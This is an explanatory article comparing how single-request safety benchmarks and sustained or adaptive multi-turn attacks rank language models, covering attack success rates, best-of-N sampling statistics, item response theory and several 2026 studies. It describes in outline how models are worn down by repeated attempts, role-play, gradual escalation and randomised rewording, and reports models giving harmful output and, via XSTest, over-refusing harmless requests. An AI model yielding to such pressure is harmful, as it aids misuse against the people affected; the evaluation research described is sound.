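# When one-turn safety tests rank AI models differently from sustained adversarial pressure

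## One-turn scores, sustained pressure, and what a ranking claims

Companies and researchers test how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to people who want help with something harmful. In most published tests, the tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, each in its own conversation, and a judge marks every reply safe or harmful. The share of safe replies is the model's score, and sorting models by score gives a ranking.

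Someone trying to misuse a model can respond to a refusal by repeating the request, rewording it or continuing the conversation. A *one-turn test* sends one request and judges one reply. A test applies *sustained pressure* if it lets the attacker try more than once, whether in new conversations or in further turns of the same one. A model that ranks high on a one-turn test may rank lower under sustained pressure, so anyone choosing between models has reason to check which kind of test produced a ranking.

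### A one-number safety score and its readers

In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University launched *HELM Safety*, a suite of tests that sums up a model's safety in one number. They explained that each developer reported its own narrow choice of safety tests, which left outsiders with little to compare. The group ran 24 models through five existing benchmarks and averaged each model's results into a score between 0 and 1. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 plainly unsafe requests and HarmBench has 321. AnthropicRedTeam draws on conversations in which people tried to get harmful output from a model. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, and BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about social bias.

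The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, relies on that number. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. The evidence it gave them in June 2026 included HELM Safety averages: 0.98 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-max-preview, 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 0.96 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 0.67 for Mistral Large. This was one of 37 indicators, and the experts could weigh it as they liked. Alibaba had the highest average but got a D- overall.

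An average can hide quite different results on individual tests. DeepSeek-v4-pro averaged 0.80 and GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 0.81. But DeepSeek's model scored 0.68 on HarmBench, 0.49 on BBQ and 0.90 on XSTest, while GLM 5.1 scored 0.80, 1.00 and 0.46. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.87, but that figure seems to leave out a BBQ score of 0.00, which would lower the average to 0.70. In the previous edition of the index, from Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench. Many models also have similar averages. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models released in 2024 and 2025 have HELM Safety averages between 0.90 and 0.98, a range that may be too narrow to distinguish them.

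Buyers, developers and regulators all use scores of this kind. Microsoft publishes a safety leaderboard for customers choosing a model, and developers consider benchmark results when deciding whether to release one. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to testing and reporting. They need not publish summaries of their safety reports for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Comparable benchmark results help establish that a model is similarly safe, which can also exempt it from outside evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. HELM Safety is now frozen because HELM's maintainers stopped adding evaluations on June 1, 2026, under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Buyers weighing newer models therefore have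 to use public trackers that are still running.

### One goal, four tests

One example of a harmful goal is to write a message that poses as a bank and talks a customer into giving up a password. A tester can put this goal to a model in four ways. The verdicts in the table are invented, with S for a safe reply and H for a harmful one.

| Test | What the attacker sends | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
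| One request | One message | S | Goal not reached |
| Ten fresh attempts | Ten messages, each in a new conversation | S S S S S S H S S S | Goal reached in 1 attempt of 10 |
| Scripted conversation | Five messages, the same for every model | S S S H S | Goal reached at turn 4; last reply safe |
| Adaptive conversation | Up to five messages, each chosen after the last reply | S S H | Goal reached at turn 3; attacker stops |

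The single request shows that the model refused once. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same request might get a different answer next time, and one result doesn't show how often that would happen.

Each *fresh attempt* begins a new conversation, so nothing from the earlier tries reaches the model. The attacker may repeat the same words or change them. The ten verdicts in the table support two descriptions that sound very different: the model refused nine times out of ten, and the attacker obtained the message.

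In a *scripted conversation*, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them to every model in the same order. This makes models easier to compare, but the comparison is inexact because, from the second turn on, each model is also responding to its own earlier replies, which differ between models. The messages also stay the same whatever the model says, so if it refuses at turn one, the message at turn two may refer to help that the model never gave.

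In an *adaptive conversation*, an attacker, either a person or another AI model, reads each reply before choosing the next message. This format comes closest to what a determined person would do, but its results are the hardest to compare across models, because different models may receive different messages and the result also depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Reusing saved transcripts as a test removes the adaptation. AnthropicRedTeam began as live conversations with human attackers, but according to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, HELM reuses the transcripts as a fixed set of questions. A model tested this way receives messages that were written in response to a different model.

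### From verdicts to rates

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the attacker obtained a reply that the judge called harmful. *ASR@k* is the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once in k attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 25 of the goals. ASR@10 is then 25%, although only 4% of the attempts succeeded.

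If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a request gets a harmful reply 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this effect explained much of the difference in a published comparison of two attack methods, which had attack success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the higher figure, the original researchers collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the attack as successful if that reply was harmful. The lower figure was based on a single reply per request. With 392 replies, even a request that gets a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one.

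Both figures were called "attack success rate" (ASR), but they estimated different quantities. Statisticians call the quantity a figure is meant to estimate its *estimand*. An ASR's estimand depends on who attacks, how often, and what counts as success.

A conversation produces a verdict at every turn, so scoring it also requires a rule for combining those verdicts. In *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models to withstand multi-turn attacks, an attack succeeds if any turn succeeds. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, only the final reply counts. The attacker wins the scripted conversation in the table above under the any-turn rule but loses it under the final-turn rule. The choice of rule can also change how models rank. When the *DistressBench* researchers gave credit for a good reply anywhere in the conversation, scores rose by different amounts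 for different models, so the new rule did not simply rescale the old scores. The medical test *TAF-MED* (2026) compares three rankings of the same models: by unsafe replies at the first turn, by unsafe replies at any turn, and by how often a safe first reply is followed by an unsafe later one.

### Scores and what they are scores of

A table of ASRs reports how often a particular judge marked each model's replies harmful, given particular requests and settings. "Model A is safer than model B" is a claim about an attribute of the models, so it should also hold for other requests and other users. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the step from the reported rates to this claim with drawing conclusions from a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, those are facts about the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment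 superior is generalising to other patients and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, when side effects and cost might matter as well.

Microsoft encourages its customers to take this step. In an announcement, it says they can use the leaderboards in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, to find "the safest model measured by Attack Success Rate". According to its technical documentation, the rates come from HarmBench requests sent directly, with no attack strategies and with Microsoft's own content filters switched off. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by how often they comply when asked plainly. The scores don't measure how well models hold out against a persistent user, though the order may well be the same. Microsoft also warns in the documentation that no single benchmark can represent the full safety of a system.

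A score's label can obscure this gap. The Future of Life Institute describes the HarmBench part of HELM Safety as a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's refusals. But according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM gives the model each harmful request directly, while the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to the requests. GPT-5.5's HarmBench score of 0.99 therefore comes from plain requests.

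Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities and traits with tests, have long dealt with this gap, and their vocabulary is useful here. The *construct* is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as a disposition to refuse harmful requests. An *item* is one test question. In AI safety, an item is one harmful goal put to the model under a stated procedure, so a single request for the bank message and a five-turn attempt to get it are two items with the same goal. The *judge* is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, and the judge's mistakes affect the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both actually give in on half of the goals, and a judge who is right 80% of the time about each. The judge's errors lean towards "safe" for one model and "harmful" for the other, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

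### The item response curve

A *latent trait*, written θ, is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from a pattern of passes and failures. *Item response theory* (IRT) is the family of statistical models that connects the two. It gives the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's trait and the item's properties. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply it with language models as the test-takers and safe replies as the correct answers. They use the two-parameter version:

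P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

Suppose model A has θ = 1.0 and model B has θ = 0.5. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, model A gives a safe reply with probability σ(1.0) = 0.73 and model B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Other items separate the two models better or worse than this one does.

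| Item | a | b | Model A (θ = 1.0) | Model B (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Very easy | 1 | −4 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Sharply discriminating | 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A test of very easy items would give both models about 0.99, which is roughly what happens at the top of HELM Safety. Model A is still ahead in every row because, when a is positive and a and b are the same for both models, the equation gives the model with the higher θ a better chance on every item. A harder test can widen or narrow the gap between their true chances but cannot reverse it.

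Researchers have to find out from data whether one θ is enough to describe how models behave. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the curve to each of eight safety benchmarks, using one reply per item, and then compared 134 models across all eight. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated traits. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The eight benchmarks therefore don't measure a single safety trait, and none of them involved sustained pressure.

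### Two questions

We can learn whether one-turn tests and tests under sustained pressure rank models differently without learning whether they measure the same thing, and vice versa.

Even if the two rankings agree, the tests may measure different traits. Height and vocabulary would put the pupils of a primary school in much the same order, since both increase with age. Similarly, a developer who works hard on refusals of plain requests may also work hard on resistance to persistent users, so models that are better at one would also be better at the other. The rankings would stop agreeing once some developer worked on only one of them.

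If the rankings disagree, the cause may be luck. On a test of 25 items like the middling one in the table, model B would beat model A about one time in six. The two tests may also have used different goals or judges. A reversal that remains after checks for all this is evidence against a single θ with the same a and b for every model, because the equation rules it out. Psychometricians would call it a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that equal traits give equal chances whatever the group or format. But the cause would still be unknown. A second trait might matter whenever an attacker persists, or one model might do unusually badly on a few goals, a pattern known as differential item functioning.

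*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored the same models on single requests and on continuing conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single requests and third in conversation, while GLM-4-32B went from sixth to first. A correlation of that size could come from two noisy tests of one trait or from two accurate tests of different but related traits.

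## How far published rankings disagree

Any two safety tests will rank the same models somewhat differently. When a study uses both one-turn and sustained tests, it matters whether anything besides the number of turns changed between them, and how large the disagreement is. Two statistics measure its size. Spearman's ρ, which is 0.73 for the adolescent-safety benchmark, is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in opposite orders. Both use the same scale, but τ is usually closer to 0 on the same data, so a τ of 0.7 can mean closer agreement than a ρ of 0.8.

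### The same goals over three turns

*TAF-MED* takes its first-turn and later scores from the same conversations, so the scores cover the same goals and little changes besides the number of turns. In each of its 500 scripted conversations, a user describes a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The user then pursues the same aim in different terms in two more messages. Eight models answered all 500 scripts, and GPT-4o labelled every reply.

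| Model | Unsafe at first turn | Unsafe at any turn | Unsafe later, after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
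| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

The models did far worse over three turns than over one, but their ranking hardly changed. Across all eight models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The four safest models at the first turn are the four safest in every column, in the same order. Three of the 28 pairs of models change places between the first-turn and any-turn columns, and the rank correlation (ρ) between those columns is 0.88.

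Some of that agreement is automatic, because an unsafe first reply counts in both columns. The last column leaves out conversations with an unsafe first reply. Four of the 28 model pairs change order between the first-turn ranking and that column, so τ is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71, and ρ is 0.81. All four reversals pair Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek v4 Pro with GPT-5.4 Mini or Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini ranked sixth at the first turn, but it later gave unsafe advice in 96.2% of the conversations it had begun safely, a higher rate than any other model.

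The labels look sound. Two physicians, who didn't know which model had written what, labelled 1,200 of the replies, and GPT-4o matched their agreed verdict on 94.3%. When the researchers resampled the 500 scenarios 5,000 times, 26 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order in the last column in at least 95% of the draws. The model settings are a bigger worry, because an earlier round of testing under less uniform settings gave noticeably different rates for several models, especially Grok 4.3, which tops the table.

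The test's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers eight models and one kind of goal, and all its messages are scripted. MultiTurnPSB, another medical test, adds adaptive attackers, which may reveal differences between models that scripted messages do not.

### Different questions in the conversation

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* also uses scripted conversations, but its two tracks contain different items. The one-turn track has 715 items, and the other has 100 conversations with four user messages each. Both cover the same ten areas of a teenager's life, including privacy, money and meeting strangers offline. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each reply or whole conversation from −2 (clearly helps the user towards harm) to +2 (safe and useful). A bare refusal gets 0, so the score measures helpfulness as well as safety.

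| Model | One-turn mean (place) | Conversation mean (place) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 (1) | 0.65 (3=) |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.87 (2) | 0.08 (6) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 (3) | −0.22 (8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 (4) | 0.77 (2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.58 (5) | 0.65 (3=) |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 (6) | 1.31 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 (7) | −0.44 (9) |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.14 (8) | 0.61 (5) |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.14 (9) | −0.14 (7) |
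| GLM-Z1-32B | −0.11 (10) | −0.84 (10) |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | −0.26 (11) | −1.28 (12) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | −0.43 (12) | −0.88 (11) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.54 (13) | −1.53 (13) |

The same four models fill the last four places on both tracks, and they account for much of the correlation of 0.73. Among the other nine, ρ is only about 0.20. That is a rough estimate, because nine models are few and removing one end of a ranking lowers almost any correlation. Still, someone choosing a model would probably choose among those nine, and their one-turn order is a poor guide to their order on the other track.

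The reversal at the top is too large to be explained by chance in which test items were sampled. On single requests, the 95% interval for the mean is 1.05 to 1.22 for InternLM2.5-20B and 0.34 to 0.58 for GLM-4-32B. In conversation, GLM-4-32B is ahead, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.54 against 0.38 to 0.91 for InternLM2.5-20B.

It is harder to say that the extra turns caused the disagreement. GLM-4-32B did better in conversation, with 13.0% negative scores compared with 35.5% on single requests. The conversations also test whether a model notices a risk that only becomes visible when it puts several messages together, which a single request can't test. The researchers warn that the difference between the single-request and conversation tracks is not an estimate of the effect of adding turns.

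The check on the judge also left out some models. One human annotator scored 150 of the replies and conversations and gave exactly the judge's score on 73.3% of them. In 38 of the 40 disagreements, the judge was harsher. If the judge is equally harsh to every model, the ranking stays the same. But the annotator's sample covered nine models and none of the four GLM models, so nobody has checked the judge on GLM-4-32B. That model's rise and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's fall from third to eighth are the two largest changes in rank in the study.

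### Fifteen closed models under adaptive attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a paper by two Cisco researchers, reports much larger reversals. They tested 15 closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, with 2,006 one-turn prompts each, or 30,090 in all. Attackers also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 adaptive conversations. Many of the one-turn prompts already use an attack method, such as impersonation, so this one-turn test is harder than HELM's, which uses plain requests.

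Places in the table run from safest to least safe. For the three Nova models, the one-turn rate is the multi-turn rate minus the change the researchers report. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The rates marked ≈ are the least certain. They are calculated from combined scores on Cisco's public leaderboard. Shvartsman's personal blog post *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* lists these scores and describes them as equally weighted. For the two remaining Claude models, the table uses the range Conley and Chang give for the whole family.

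| Model | One-turn ASR | Adaptive ASR | Change in points | Place, one-turn → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 12 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 1 → 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | ≈9.6% | 12.18% | ≈+3 | 8–9 → 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | ≈9.6% | 12.61% | ≈+3 | 8–9 → 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ≈2.6% | 12.97% | ≈+10 | 2–6 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.36% | +10 to +11 | 2–6 → 6 |
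| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.53% | +10 to +11 | 2–6 → 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 | 2–6 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 7 → 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 2–6 → 10 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 14 → 11 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 15 → 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 11 → 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 10 → 14 |
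| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 13 → 15 |

These figures give a ρ of roughly 0.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite moves from twelfth place to first. Fewer than 3% of one-turn prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4, but a quarter of the adaptive attacks did, which puts it behind the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Seven models have adaptive rates between 11% and 16.2%. With about 466 attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order within that group is largely uncertain, but the largest moves are far outside that margin.

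No single style of attack explains the spread between models. The researchers sorted the adaptive attacks into five broad families, including role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, the families' success rates range only from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within every family, the rates for the most and least resistant models differ by at least 79 percentage points.

### Two banks of prompts

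Conley and Chang conclude that the two kinds of test measure overlapping but distinct properties. That follows from their data only if the two sets of prompts cover the same goals. They don't state this in their account of the method, and the prompt labels suggest otherwise. The one-turn prompts have labels such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while those for the adaptive attacks include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Every model was tested on the same two sets, so each ranking is a reasonable comparison in itself. But the difference between the rankings could come from the goals, the methods of attack or the number of turns.

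Nova Lite's ASR was 34.74 points lower under the adaptive attacks than in the one-turn test, which suggests that the adaptive attacks had other goals, began with milder messages, or that successes were counted differently. If each conversation had opened with a prompt from the one-turn test and a success at any turn had counted, the later turns could only have added successes, apart from chance variation.

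It is unclear what Conley and Chang count as one attack. They define an adaptive attack as an interactive attempt that can run over several turns, but they count about 4.8 attacks per conversation and take successes from records of individual exchanges. If an "attack" is only part of a conversation, the share of conversations with at least one success is higher than the rates in the table, and the difference could vary by model.

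The researchers used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them, and they do not report how often people agree with those labels. If labelling errors were more common for some models than for others, they could have changed the ranking. The choice of prompts could also have affected it. Cisco's team picked them partly for their high success rates, which would put the models on which the team first observed those successes at a disadvantage.

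Cisco also has a commercial interest. It sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and when it announced the study it argued that if no model is safe under repeated attack, protection has to come from outside the model. Its earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), carries a notice that its findings are meant to highlight risks and "the value of professional AI security solutions". In that study, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times the one-turn rates and reached 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. A security company gains from high multi-turn rates but has less to gain from any particular ranking of models. The three Nova models, which did better under adaptive attack, don't help Cisco's case for its product.

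One of the study's comparisons avoids most of these problems. The study tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, using the same two banks each time. Turning reasoning on lowered the one-turn rate by about 10 points and the adaptive rate by about 45. Both tests therefore ranked the reasoning setting as safer, but the one-turn result greatly understated the difference under adaptive attack.

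*TAF-MED* also includes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In Cisco's data, GPT-5.4 does better than Mini on one-turn prompts and worse under adaptive attack. In *TAF-MED*'s medical conversations, where the goal stays the same at every turn, GPT-5.4 remains ahead throughout. Perhaps adaptive attackers find a weakness in GPT-5.4 that scripted messages don't expose, or the goals in Cisco's second bank happen to be ones Mini handles better. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

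### Rank changes without extra turns

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports the most striking disagreement. It compares how 24 models rank on a static safety leaderboard, which averages nine existing tests, and on its own "dynamic" benchmark. The two rankings had a τ of −0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.36.

"Dynamic" here means newly written. A language model drafts harmful requests based on records of real incidents involving AI, and three small models answer them so that later drafts can be made harder or easier. The final selection favours requests on which models disagree. Each request still gets one reply, so the comparison shows how far a ranking can move between two one-turn tests, but it doesn't measure the effect of sustained pressure.

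The disagreement came mostly from combining two kinds of test in the static average. Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use content-moderation software to check the model's output for harmful language. The average of the seven refusal tests agrees fairly well with the new benchmark (τ = 0.67), but the average of the two moderation tests does not (τ = −0.12). Deniz and colleagues call this problem construct mixing, where a leaderboard combines two attributes into one number and the resulting ranking reflects neither.

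The researchers' explanation of why the two conflict is less convincing. The Qwen 3.5 models refuse 98–99% of the new requests but score only about 42% on one of the moderation tests. They say the score is low because refusals leave little text for the software to flag. But a reply with nothing to flag should get a high safety score, so the low one needs another explanation.

The near-zero figure also depends heavily on the Qwen 3.5 family. Its five models take the last five places on the static leaderboard but five of the top seven on the new benchmark. Without them, the τ calculated from the published scores is about 0.26. For the ten models that HELM Safety also covers, the τ for the same static average is 0.47.

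HELM's own average agrees more closely with the new benchmark on those ten models, with a τ of 0.60. But XSTest, the component that penalises overcaution, has a τ of −0.51, so a model can rank lower on HELM Safety for the same caution that raises its rank on a refusal test. A comparison between HELM Safety and a test under sustained pressure will therefore pick up differences unrelated to persistence, unless it treats the components separately.

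The scores of individual models in Deniz and colleagues' paper should be read with caution. Gemma-3-27B answers 85.5% of the new requests safely in the main ranking, but it has a rate of 13.5% in a comparison of two judges, apparently under the same main judge. Several other models have smaller discrepancies. The contrast between refusal tests and moderation tests is better supported, since it appears in separate analyses of two halves of the benchmark.

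Rankings also change when researchers vary only the benchmark and the scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under many combinations of the two. Models near the top and bottom mostly stayed there. The ranks of the seven models in the middle had standard deviations between 1.30 and 2.57 places, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

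Some disagreement is therefore normal even between two one-turn tests. In *SSP-Bench*, model rankings on the seven refusal tests correlate with rankings on the new requests at a ρ of 0.85. *TAF-MED*'s 0.81 and the adolescent benchmark's 0.73 are not much lower. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a ρ of about 0.8 between a one-turn test and a sustained one is weak evidence that persistence reorders models. Cisco's figure of roughly 0.5 is clearly lower, but the goals in that study probably changed along with the number of turns.

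| Study | Models | Type of pressure | Agreement with the one-turn ranking | Goals matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAF-MED* | 8 | Scripted conversation, three turns | ρ = 0.81, τ = 0.71 | Yes |
| *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* | 13 | Scripted conversation, four turns | ρ = 0.73 | Same ten areas, different items |
| Conley and Chang | 15 | Adaptive conversation | ρ ≈ 0.5 | Not stated; category labels differ |
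| Deniz and colleagues, all nine static tests | 24 | None: new one-turn requests | τ = −0.016 | No |
| Deniz and colleagues, seven refusal tests | 24 | None: new one-turn requests | ρ = 0.85, τ = 0.67 | No |
| *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* | 13 | None: other benchmarks and scoring methods | Ends stable, middle places move | No |

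## Why the order changes with more attempts and more turns

Two models can swap ranks when the attacker gets more tries, even if the goals and the judge stay the same. This can happen when each attempt starts fresh, because some models have a small chance of failing on many goals and others have a large chance of failing on a few. In a conversation, each reply also depends on the earlier turns, and some models become more likely to comply as the attacker persists, while others become less likely to.

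### Uneven weakness across goals

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies to a single goal, and p can differ from goal to goal. If a tester has n goals and a fresh attempt at goal i succeeds with probability p_i, the expected ASR@k is the average of that chance over the goals:

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

At k = 1 the formula reduces to the average of the p_i, which is the one-turn rate. At higher k, the result also depends on how spread out the p_i are.

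In an invented example, Model A fails 1% of the time on every goal, while Model B always fails on 5% of the goals and never on the rest.

| Attempts per goal (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5% |

On a one-turn test, B looks five times worse than A. B's rate stays at 5% with more attempts, because the first attempt already reveals every goal that B will ever fail on. A's rate after k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which passes 5% when k exceeds ln 0.95 / ln 0.99, or about 5.1, so the order flips at the sixth attempt.

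A goal starts to count against a model once k reaches roughly 1/p. A one-turn test ranks models by their average p, and a test with very many attempts ranks them by how many goals have a p that isn't practically zero. Among models with the same one-turn rate, the one whose p is equal across goals has the highest ASR@k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises less and less steeply as p grows.

Whether the ranking flips also depends on what the attacker wants. ASR@k describes the chances of an attacker who keeps trying for one particular harmful answer. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer could instead pick a new goal at random for each attempt. Only the average p matters in that case, so B stays worse at every k. After 100 attempts, this attacker's chance of at least one success is 63% against A and 99% against B.

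Judge error builds up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, a model that never fails will produce the same column as model A. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave a 100% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% under a stricter AI judge.

### The same one-turn rate with a different spread

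Chouldechova and colleagues show that the spread can change while the average stays the same. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, under 49 sampling settings. These included temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They collected 49 replies to each request under each setting and calculated how often a single reply was harmful and how often at least one of the 49 was.

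The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, while the single-reply rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. At low temperatures, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so most goals have a p close to 0 or 1. Raising the temperature lowered p for many goals but moved it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but over 49 attempts the goals that moved off zero add far more successes than the others lose.

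As an extreme example, suppose one model always fails on 20% of goals and never on the rest, while another fails 20% of the time on every goal. Both score 20% on a one-turn test, but the first has a best-of-49 rate of 20% and the second a rate of almost 100%. Temperature affects how much a model's responses vary between attempts, so the same model can rank differently at different temperatures, and a comparison of models at their default settings partly reflects differences in those settings.

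Repeating a plain request can draw out a harmful reply nearly as often as a deliberate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 plain requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were not very harmful to begin with, so the 83% is better evidence of the effect of repetition than of danger.

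### Fitting the spread with a Beta distribution

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the distribution gives

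ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the share of goals not yet reached shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If α is 0.5, for example, making four times as many attempts halves that share. A small α means that many goals have a p very close to zero, so progress is slow. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as a sign of fast growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

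They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using three kinds of attack and two judges. One attack makes random surface changes to a request's text. With HarmBench's own judge, the fitted parameters for this attack were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for GPT-4.1-mini, and α = 0.81 and β = 14.31 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four rows below come from putting these values into the formula, and the last row is the measured rate.

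| Attempts per goal | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 50 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 93% | 98% |

GPT-4.1-mini looks almost three times worse than Llama-3.1-8B on one attempt, but Llama-3.1-8B is worse after about 50. This is a mild, real-data version of the crossing between models A and B. The gap at 1,000 attempts is about eight goals out of 159, and it disappears with the other judge, under which the two models finish at 88.6% and 88.0%. That judge was GPT-4.1-mini, so it was grading its own replies. Uneven weakness can reverse a ranking, but it usually didn't in this small comparison. In the other five combinations of attack and judge, the model that was worse on one attempt was still worse after 1,000, if only barely.

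The ranking of attack methods can also change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-changes attack starts behind one that uses a trained model to write additions to the request, but overtakes it at 15 attempts. The trained attack's fitted values, α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, describe a U-shaped curve, which means the attack works almost every time on some goals and almost never on others, much as in model B.

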